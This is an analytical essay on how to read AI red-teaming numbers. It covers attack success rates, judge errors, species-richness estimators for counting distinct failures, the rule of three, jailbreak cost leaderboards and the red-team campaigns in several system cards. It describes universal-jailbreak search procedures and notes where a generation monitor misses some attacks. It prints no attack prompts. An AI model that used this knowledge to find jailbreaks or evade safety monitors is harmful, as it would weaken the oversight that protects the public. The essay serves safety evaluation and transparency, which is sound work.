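Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts, taking 49 replies to each prompt under each of 49 randomness settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed about the same at most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose as the settings became more random, because more prompts then had at least a small chance of succeeding. Combining random settings with many tries and counting only the best one seems to explain most of the effect that led an earlier study to conclude that some settings make a model more vulnerable.

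Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing jailbreaks that get many tries with plain repetition of the prompt, and also with a harder baseline that makes a small random change to the prompt before each try.

They also warn against comparing success rates between kinds of harm, because the prompts about one harm may be much easier than the prompts about another. If a model fails more often on adult content than on hate speech, the difference may come from the choice of prompts. The comparison would make more sense if both sets of prompts were samples of what real users ask.

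Measurement validity fails when the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another. In one study, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Assistants A and B don't clearly meet the first condition. Both teams made ten attempts an hour, but each chose its own goals and techniques. B's team had 7.2 verified findings per 100 attempts and A's had 4.8. B could be less safe, or its team could have been more skilled.

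### Why new failures get rarer

Dividing distinct failures by hours causes a further problem, even if two teams work in exactly the same way, because repeats become more common as testing continues. Suppose that an assistant has ten failures that are equally easy to trigger. The first finding is always new. Once a team has found five, the next finding has a 50% chance of being a repeat, and once it has found nine, a 90% chance. In practice some failures are much easier to trigger than others, and teams tend to find those early and keep finding them.

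A's rate of 0.12 distinct failures an hour averages a productive start with 75 later hours in which most findings were probably repeats, while B's rate of 0.36 covers only the start. A fairer comparison would use the number of distinct failures A's team would have found in 25 hours.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large sample of animals and a small one. They solve it by *rarefaction*, which means shrinking the larger sample at random. *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (Hurlbert, 1971) gives the exact formula for the average number of species left in the reduced sample. A's team made 48 verified findings in 100 hours, so 25 hours' worth is 12. We therefore calculate how many distinct failures 12 findings drawn at random from the 48 would include on average.

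A failure with a single finding is in the draw only if that finding is among the 12. The chance is 12/48, or 25%.

The draw misses a failure with two findings only if it leaves out both. The chance that it leaves out the first is 36/48. If it does, 35 of the other 47 findings are also left out, so the chance that it leaves out the second too is 35/47. The chance of leaving out both is the product, 0.56, so the draw includes this failure 44% of the time.

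For a failure with g findings, the same reasoning gives

chance of being in the draw = 1 − (36/48) × (35/47) × … (g fractions in all)

Applying this to A's 12 distinct failures gives the following.

| Findings per failure | Number of failures | Chance each is in the draw | Expected number in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 44% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 70% | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1 | 78% | 0.78 |
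| 6 | 1 | 84% | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1 | 92% | 0.92 |
| 12 | 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **7.0** |

A would have about seven distinct failures after 25 hours, compared with B's nine. B still looks worse, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 3. The number of distinct failures in the draw typically varies by about one either way, and B's count also depends partly on luck, so a gap of two is weak evidence that B is less safe.

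B's team made 18 findings. A random sample of 18 of A's findings would contain 8.5 distinct failures on average, so B's findings are hardly more varied than A's. B is ahead after 25 hours mainly because more of its team's attempts succeeded.

Drawing at random assumes that A's team worked in much the same way throughout. If the log records times, the team can count the distinct failures it had actually found by hour 25. A large difference between that count and 7.0 would suggest that the team changed its methods or needed time to learn how to attack the assistant.

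### Estimating what is left

The group sizes also give a rough idea of what each team missed. Failures found only once are especially informative, because the team came close to missing them. There are probably many more failures left to find if most have turned up only once, and few if nearly all have turned up several times.

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, turned this into an estimate, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next finding is new is

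chance = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of failures found exactly once and n is the number of findings. To see why, imagine shuffling A's 48 findings and turning them over one by one. The last one shows a failure that hasn't already appeared only if it is one of the three singles, and the chance of that is 3/48, or about 6%. For B it is 6/18, or 33%.

Dividing the singles by hours instead of findings gives the current rate of discovery. A's team can expect about 3/100 = 0.03 new failures per extra hour, or one every 33 hours. B's team can expect 6/25 = 0.24, or one about every four hours. An extra day of testing would therefore be much better spent on B.

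Chao (1984), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Number of Classes in a Population*, gives a way to estimate the total number. In the *Chao1* estimate, S is the number of distinct failures found so far and f₂ is the number found exactly twice:

total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

| | Found (S) | Found once (f₁) | Found twice (f₂) | Chance next finding is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6% | 12 + 9/6 = 13.5 |
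| Assistant B | 9 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 9 + 36/4 = 18 |

By this estimate, A's team missed one or two failures and B's team missed nine, half of the total. Chao1 is best read as a minimum, because any number of failures could be too rare to appear in either log.

A single merging decision can also change B's estimate substantially. If a reviewer decided that two of B's singles were the same failure, B would have eight distinct failures, including four singles and three pairs, and the estimated total would drop from 18 to 10.7. A narrow merging rule creates more singles, so it increases both the count and the estimate of what was missed.

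Neither method estimates how severe the missing failures are. Nine mild failures and nine critical ones would lead to the same estimate.

### People don't search at random

Software testers have used these methods on fuzzers. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in the wild and each new behaviour of the software as a species. A tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new, and stop when that chance is low enough.

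The estimates assume that each draw is independent and that the chances of each outcome stay the same. A simple fuzzer comes close to meeting these assumptions, but many fuzzers build on inputs that have already produced something new, so the chances change as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers.

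Human red teamers adapt even more freely, and they tend to reuse techniques that work. Suppose B's team successfully repeated the attack behind one of its singles ten more times. B would then have 28 findings and five singles, and the chance that the next finding is new would seem to fall from 33% to 18%. The estimated total would fall from 18 to about 15, even though the assistant would have as many undiscovered failures as before.

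Red teamers also change targets. A's team may have run out of ideas for one kind of harm, and 6% may be a fair estimate if it carries on in the same way. The chance could be much higher if it turned to a kind of harm it had never tested. For instance, the estimates can't include malicious code if nobody on the team ever asks for any.

Good-Turing and Chao1 can also overestimate how many failures were missed. A bounty that pays only for new failures discourages people from submitting repeats, so most failures in the log will appear only once. Both estimates would then be high even if the red teamers had found nearly every failure.

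A team can reduce these problems by setting aside part of its budget for a more systematic search and calculating its estimates only from that part of the log. In this search, a program assigns goals and techniques at random, and people don't share results until the end. Alternatively, two teams can work separately and compare their lists. If each finds ten failures and five are on both lists, each team found half of the other's failures. This suggests that each found about half of all the failures, so the total is about 20. This estimate will be too low if both teams look in the same obvious places.

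### When a search finds nothing

Good-Turing gives a useless answer when a team has no findings, because it would divide zero by zero. But a team can still calculate how common successes could be without its having noticed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

When n attempts all fail, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate at about 3/n. If the rate were higher than that, n attempts would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success. A hundred failed attempts are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, and 10,000 with up to about 0.03%.

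A's team made 1,000 attempts without finding a high or critical failure, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who used a program to make 10,000 attempts would succeed about 30 times.

The real limit could also be much higher. If A's team had only 50 different ideas for attacks and reworded each one 20 times, using 50 for n would be more accurate and would give a limit of 6%. The rule also assumes that the judge would have flagged any severe failure.

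Above all, the limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. *Llama 2* reports that the chat model with 7 billion parameters gave toxic replies to 0% of the prompts in a standard test. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an automated attacker with only 137 million parameters, rewarded for trying new things, found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from the same model. The 0% result may have been accurate for the prompts in the standard test, but it was weak evidence about other prompts.

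### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures effort in money. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues put the cost for Gemini at $278. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000.

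The figures of $58 and $278 are averages: the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker could spend less. If each candidate has the same chance of working, about half of all attackers would break Grok for less than $40. The choice of unit also matters, since Gemini was 3.5 times as hard to break as Grok by number of candidates but 4.8 times as hard by cost.

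Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and that an average treats minor variants as separate successes. They therefore also calculate a stricter figure, for an attacker who works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate at random and try it on eight requests.
2. Drop it if it succeeds on fewer than half.
3. Otherwise, test it on about a hundred requests.
4. Stop if it succeeds on at least 75% of them. If not, pick another candidate.

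The estimated cost is roughly

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
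| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The claim that two of the four models broke for under $300 therefore depends on using the average. Gemini costs more than $300 to break in every area by the stricter measure. The order of the areas also changes. The announcement gives cyberattacks as Grok's weakest area, at $24, but the table shows them as the most expensive of the four areas where Grok failed. If the attacker skips the quick test on eight requests, the costs rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The models stay in the same order throughout, so we can be more confident in the ranking than in the prices.

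The redundancy factor raises the estimated cost when the successful candidates resemble each other. If ten equally good jailbreaks each share half of their building blocks with every other one, they count as fewer than two, and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high. I'm not convinced that this adjustment belongs in a cost estimate. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who tries candidates at random will find a working one after about 90 tries on average, whether the ten are near-copies or completely different. The adjustment makes more sense for a developer, who may be able to stop all ten near-copies with one fix.

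The $14,200 figure comes from the rule of three. Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues calculate the cost as if about three candidates had worked. All 12 such entries are identical even though the models' prices differ, so they are better read as a shared limit on what the test could detect than as 12 separate estimates.

They describe the figure as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. That slightly overstates the result, because the formula estimates an average cost, not a minimum. If the average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for $1,420 or less. A rate of three in 1,000 could also leave a lot to find. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, though most of those would presumably be variants of a few ideas.

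Other features of the test make the models look harder to break than they may be. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong safeguards. Its automatic judges also missed about 24% of real successes. At that rate, a candidate that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and miss the cut-off.

However, the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker who had to build one would spend much more, mostly in time, so FAR.AI says the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices.

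### A fixed number of tries

Another solution is to fix the effort and report how often attackers succeed within it. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, does this in a tracker that covers 78 models. As of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse break within one attempt:

| | Chemical | Biological |
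|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The limit is 15 attacks for prompt injections hidden in material the model reads. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's report, gives figures of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection and GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% for chemical misuse do not show similar resistance, because Argon's figure allows 15 attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol's allows one. If all of Argon's test cases were equally hard, 2.3% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.16% for a single attempt. If attacks always succeeded on a few cases and never on the rest, the rate for a single attempt would also be 2.3%. The true rate must be somewhere in between, and it would still describe a different kind of attack from the one GPT-6.2 Sol faced.

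Gray Swan's competitions also show how unevenly success is spread between people. One set of totals lists 4,508 red teamers, 5.7 million attempts and 157,308 successes, or 2.8% of attempts. (Gray Swan counts each message in a conversation as an attempt.) Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, about 1,260, with a 2.8% chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, but differences in skill probably matter too. The 2.8% is therefore a poor guide to what either a beginner or an expert would achieve.

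A single limit can also hide which model is safer. Suppose one model always fails in 3% of test cases and never in the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt in every case. Within one attempt the failure rates are 3% and 1%, so the second model looks safer, but within 15 attempts they are 3% and 14%, so the first does. A casual user might make one attempt and a determined attacker hundreds, so it would help if developers reported success rates for several limits, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

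## Judging the red-team numbers in current system cards

Current system cards contain numbers for most of the steps from effort to severity, but seldom for all of them in one exercise. A developer usually runs several *campaigns* before a release, each with its own testers and way of counting. Readers have to keep the numbers from different campaigns separate, which is difficult.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an assistant that can browse the web and run code. Three groups attacked its safeguards against biological misuse. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions. FAR.AI spent 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some but not all layers of the defences. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds.

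VentureBeat merged these into a single exercise in which 16 researchers had 40 hours and found seven universal exploits. OpenAI gives no hours for the seven attacks, but a reader of VentureBeat's account might conclude that a universal jailbreak took less than six hours to find.

### Three OpenAI cards, step by step

The table traces nine campaigns from that card, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means that OpenAI gives no figure for that step in its account of the campaign. (The API is the interface through which other software uses a model.)

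| Campaign | Effort | Attempts | Flagged | Verified | Distinct | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, expert testers | 16 people | – | 110 | – | – | 16 above a risk threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, FAR.AI | 40 hours | – | – | – | 3 partial | – |
| ChatGPT agent, UK AISI | 4 rounds | – | – | 7 reproduced | 7 universal | – |
| GPT-5, biologists using the API | 19 people, 380 hours | – | 46 | – | – | 3 practically useful |
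| GPT-5, Gray Swan | – | 28,367 | 277 | Sample of 60 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5, prompt injection | 2 groups, 2 weeks | – | 47 | – | – | 10 "notable" |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | Over 70 people | Almost 1 million | – | – | – | In words only |
| GPT-6 Astra, automated search | 200,000 GPU-hours | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, private firms | 4 firms | – | – | – | None qualified | Criteria only |

No row is complete, and some of the entries need explaining.

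The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought that 110 of their 179 submissions showed unsafe behaviour. They judged the other 69 safe but worth a look, including 25 in which the assistant had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures above the threshold could be much lower than 16. The 16 make up 9% of the submissions, but this isn't an attack success rate, because the testers didn't submit attempts they thought had failed.

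In the prompt injection campaign against GPT-5, testers reported 47 findings, and OpenAI describes ten as notable without defining the word. The other 37 could be false alarms, repeats or mild failures. At least some were probably real, since OpenAI planned further work after the release on risks it hadn't yet dealt with.

The 19 biologists testing GPT-5 filed 46 reports of possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours, which OpenAI calculates as one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information specific enough to be practically useful for developing a weapon, which is one every 127 hours. Both rates are correct, so a newspaper could make GPT-5 sound easy or hard to break by choosing which one to report. The biologists also shared a chat channel and built on each other's discoveries. That probably helped them find more, but it makes repeats likely, and OpenAI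 doesn't say how many different techniques the 46 reports contained.

Microsoft's red team had almost a million adversarial conversations with GPT-5. According to OpenAI, the team concluded that attacks tailored over several turns may occasionally succeed and generally cause harm of moderate severity. The size of the test doesn't help much without a count of successes, because "occasionally" could mean one conversation in a thousand, which would be about 1,000 successes, or one in 100,000, which would be about ten.

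GPT-6 Astra's automated search has the largest effort figure and the least accompanying information. The 200,000 GPU-hours cover only the computing time that Astra itself used in one part of the search, expressed as hours on an older chip, the A100. A single A100 would take about 23 years to do the work. Computing time can't be converted into a number of attempts, because a long task with many tool calls can use thousands of times as much as a short refusal. An inefficient attacker would also raise the figure. OpenAI notes that its newer attackers test more effectively with the same amount of computing.

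ChatGPT agent's card also reports a direct test of capability gain. People with scientific training outside biology took two quizzes on producing biological weapons, one with the assistant and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one subject they averaged 50.5% with the assistant and 44.7% without it. On the other they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI concludes that the assistant had no large effect. The study had only enough participants to detect a large effect, so a moderate one remains possible.

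### Comparisons between models

Some red-team figures in these cards are comparisons between two models, not counts of failures. In one GPT-5 campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to get help with planning violent attacks. Each prompt went to both GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and the testers judged the two replies without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5 safer 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 63.7% to 66.5%). In a smaller comparison on biological weapons, the figure was 60% (interval 53% to 67%).

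This design removes the main difficulty in comparing assistants A and B, since the same people tested both models with the same prompts for the same number of hours. But a win rate can't show how often either model failed. GPT-5 would also win if both replies were dangerous but its own was slightly vaguer. OpenAI attributes the result partly to how much detail the models gave.

GPT-6 Astra's system card compares models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts about cyberattacks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0%. The gap is misleadingly large because the older models faced attacks chosen for working on models like them. OpenAI explains that the attackers were trying to break GPT models and that the prompts were meant to defeat the earlier ones. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes it less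 likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

A prompt injection test in the same card is easier to interpret. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts at a scenario. The estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chart also covers one and ten attempts, which shows how repeated attempts change the result.

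### The campaign closest to a full chain

Gray Swan's campaign against GPT-5 comes closest to covering every step. Participants attacked the model on Gray Swan's public platform, pursuing ten goals related to biological weapons. Each goal had a *rubric*, a scoring sheet that listed what a dangerous answer would contain.

Red teamers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 jailbreak reports that OpenAI calls high quality. OpenAI gives the attack success rate as 0.98%, which is the share of attempts that led to such a report, not the share of the ten goals that anyone reached. It's unclear whether an attempt was a conversation or a single message. If it was a message and conversations averaged four messages, the rate per conversation would be about 3.9%.

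The 277 reports are best treated as flagged outputs, because OpenAI reviewed only 60 of them. It sorted the reports into six groups by jailbreak, took ten from each, and checked whether its *generation monitor*, a separate model that reads replies and blocks dangerous ones, would have stopped them. The monitor would have blocked 58. The other two were acceptable replies that the rubrics had wrongly scored as failures.

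Some of the 58 blocked replies may have been harmless. In a separate test on difficult examples, only 65% of those the monitor flagged were dangerous, because OpenAI had tuned it to miss as little as possible and accepted more false alarms as a result.

Even if all 58 were real, the number of verified findings would depend on the sizes of the six groups, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If the groups were equal, about 268 of the 277 reports would be real. But if one group had 227 reports and the others had ten each, and both mistakes came from the large group, only about 232 would be real, because two mistakes in a sample of ten suggest that a fifth of that group was false.

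The result of 58 out of 60 is also weaker evidence of the monitor's reliability than it appears, because OpenAI checked only ten replies per jailbreak. A monitor that missed a quarter of a jailbreak's dangerous replies would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. UK AISI, which tested the same model, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card, but says that anyone developing this jailbreak on the public product would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account.

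The six groups are the distinct failures, with an average of 46 reports each. OpenAI doesn't state its rule for merging reports into groups. It took ten examples from each group, so every group has at least ten reports and no jailbreak turned up only once. The Good-Turing estimate would then put the chance that the next report shows something new at zero. That's hard to believe when thousands of attempts came from people inventing their own attacks. More likely, whoever sorted the reports put unusual ones into the nearest large group. If so, the six groups are a fair summary of what mostly worked but a poor basis for estimating what the participants missed.

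The last step, severity, is missing. A reply could count among the 277 whether it gave a few textbook facts or a usable protocol. There is no good reason to apply the biologists' share of useful reports, 3 in 46, because the two campaigns chose their reports differently. If that share did apply, about 18 of the 277 would be practically useful.

The record of the biologists' campaign includes people, hours and a judgement of severity, while the record of Gray Swan's includes attempts, a checked sample and distinct failures. Recording all six for both campaigns would have given readers a nearly complete account of each.

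### What "no universal jailbreak" rules out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers tests of the cyber safeguards by UK AISI, a bug bounty, internal red teamers and other outside testers. Overall, it describes breaking those safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Anthropic's best-known claim about Fable 5 is that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own teams attacked the safeguards "for thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. The claim comes from a public statement on access to the two models, where Anthropic also says that none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak. The number of hours is an order of magnitude for all the testers together, so it shouldn't be quoted as an exact figure or as the work of any one group.

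If "thousands" means at least 2,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak every 670 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers working 40 hours each would find about six on average. If it means 9,000 hours, the limit is one every 3,000 hours, and the same attackers would find at most one or two on average. So the claim only loosely limits how easy such jailbreaks were to find.

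The calculation wrongly treats all hours as alike. OpenAI, for example, gave UK AISI its internal rules on biological misuse, the reasoning of its monitoring models and unreleased versions of its safeguards. It also switched off some defences so that testers could probe the others separately. An hour with that access is far more useful than an hour at an ordinary chat window. And if finding a jailbreak takes months of building on earlier results, 50 people working for 40 hours each cannot replace one person working for 2,000.

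The definition of a universal jailbreak also varies. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that gets answers to all ten of its test questions, while FAR.AI's leaderboard requires success on 75% of the requests in one area. A jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would pass FAR.AI's test, but if its successes were independent, it would get answers to all ten of OpenAI's questions only about 11% of the time. As of July 2026, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others were still working on a standard definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

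A claim about universal jailbreaks doesn't cover narrower failures, which can matter a great deal. Anthropic classed the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June as minor, so its claim still stood when US export controls took the model offline. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another case, in which a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one. 0DIN claims that it already had 11 ways around Fable 5's safeguards on file before the jailbreak that made headlines. That count is unconfirmed, and a company that buys such reports has an interest in a high number. Even if all 11 are real, Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks could still be true.

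GPT-6 Astra's card makes a similar claim with a more explicit standard. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks that unlock behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model capable enough to carry it out. For cyberattacks, OpenAI checked the second condition with a benchmark of exploit-writing tasks. No jailbreak met both conditions. The standard is sensible because jailbreaks often make a model less capable. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks met only the first condition, or how long the firms searched.

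The card also contains evidence of lesser failures. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added defences against them, but it doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found. The searches had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, which may be why they succeeded where the firms didn't. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got a substantive reply, though SecureBio has noted that such replies vary widely in risk.

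A negative result can depend heavily on the testers. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, in every round of pre-release testing. Astra may well be much harder to break, as its other results suggest. But the four firms' negative result can't show that until testers with UK AISI's level of skill and access have searched and failed.

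The number of hours spent on red teaming, taken alone, supports even weaker conclusions. SC Media reports that at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 after its release, although red teamers had spent about 5,000 hours on it. The claims don't contradict the system card, which also includes successful jailbreaks. The 5,000 hours measure effort, but some readers evidently took them as a sign that nothing was left to find.

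### What developers withhold, and what they could publish

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. OpenAI leaves out the details of prompt injection attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid "providing a roadmap for future attackers". In Astra's card, OpenAI withholds the names of products in which the model found new vulnerabilities, because their makers may not have fixed them yet. The second reason no longer applies once the vulnerabilities are fixed, but a jailbreak prompt may remain useful for years if someone can adapt it to the next model.

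Developers probably also withhold some details for commercial reasons. Testing hours and testers' names would show competitors what a developer spends on safety and whom it hires. But OpenAI has already reported 380 hours for one GPT-5 campaign and 28,367 attempts for another, so it evidently doesn't consider such figures too sensitive to publish.

A third reason is that the developer has fixed the failures, so a detailed account of them seems out of date. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven of UK AISI's universal attacks on ChatGPT agent. But AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* argues that because OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red teamers found, it is now unclear how hard vulnerabilities are to find. There is no count yet for the repaired system, since the seven attacks were found before the patches.

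The number of new attacks found in each round would have helped here. UK AISI worked in four rounds, with repairs in between. If it found four attacks, then two, then one, then none, the repairs were probably making new attacks harder to find, but if it found one, one, two and three, they probably weren't. Both sequences add up to seven, and an attacker couldn't learn from either how any of the attacks worked. Readers would also need the hours spent on each round, since a short final round would also find few attacks.

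Most of the dashes in the table also stand for facts that nobody could use to build a jailbreak: the number of attempts, the share of flags that reviewers rejected, the rule for merging repeats, the size of each group and the number of failures in each severity band. Without these facts, an outsider can't check whether "10 notable issues" means ten serious failures or ten wordings of the same failure.

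Breakdowns by subject need more care. If a card listed 12 unrepaired failures in chemistry and none in biology, attackers would know where to start. A developer could report one total for all subjects until it has fixed the failures, then publish the breakdown.

Some of the evidence behind a count can't be made public, because checking whether a finding is real means reading the dangerous reply. UK AISI already sees confidential material from OpenAI, so it or a similar organisation could draw 100 findings at random from a developer's log, check and group them without seeing the developer's decisions, and publish how often its decisions matched the developer's. This would keep the attacks private and give readers some reason to trust the count.

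### Assistants A and B from the first step to the last

In an invented example, assistant A's red team made 1,000 attempts in 100 hours, and assistant B's made 250 in 25 hours.

| Step | Assistant A | Assistant B | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 60 | 20 | A |
| Verified findings | 48 | 18 | A |
| Distinct failures | 12 | 9 | A |
| Weighted total (weights 1, 10, 100 and 1,000) | 30 | 1,026 | B |
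| Distinct failures at 25 hours | 7.0 | 9 | B |

A looks worse at the first step, but B looks worse at the last. The two rows in which B is worse rely on different evidence, since the weighted total depends mostly on one critical rating and the figures at 25 hours aren't weighted by severity.

Multiplying each failure's severity points by its chance of turning up in 25 hours adjusts for severity and effort together. A's ten low failures count for one point each and its two medium failures for ten each, so A's expected total is between 11 and 24, depending on whether the medium failures were among the rarest or the most common. B's expected total for the same time is 1,026. If the critical rating is right, B is the assistant whose release should wait, although its developer could truthfully advertise a third as many flagged outputs as A's.

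### What a report has to state

A red-team count is usable if the report also states:

- which version of the system the team attacked, with which safeguards switched on and what access
- how many people searched, for how many hours and in how many attempts, and what counted as an attempt
- what the testers were told to look for, with the number of attempts in each harm category
- who or what judged the attempts, and how often a check of both flagged and unflagged outputs found the judge wrong
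- how many outputs the judge flagged and how many of those reviewers confirmed
- the rule for merging repeats, the number of distinct failures and the number of findings in each
- the severity scale, who applied it and how many distinct failures fell in each band
- which failures the developer has repaired, and what a new search found afterwards
- for a claim that testers found nothing, what would have counted and how many lesser failures they found.
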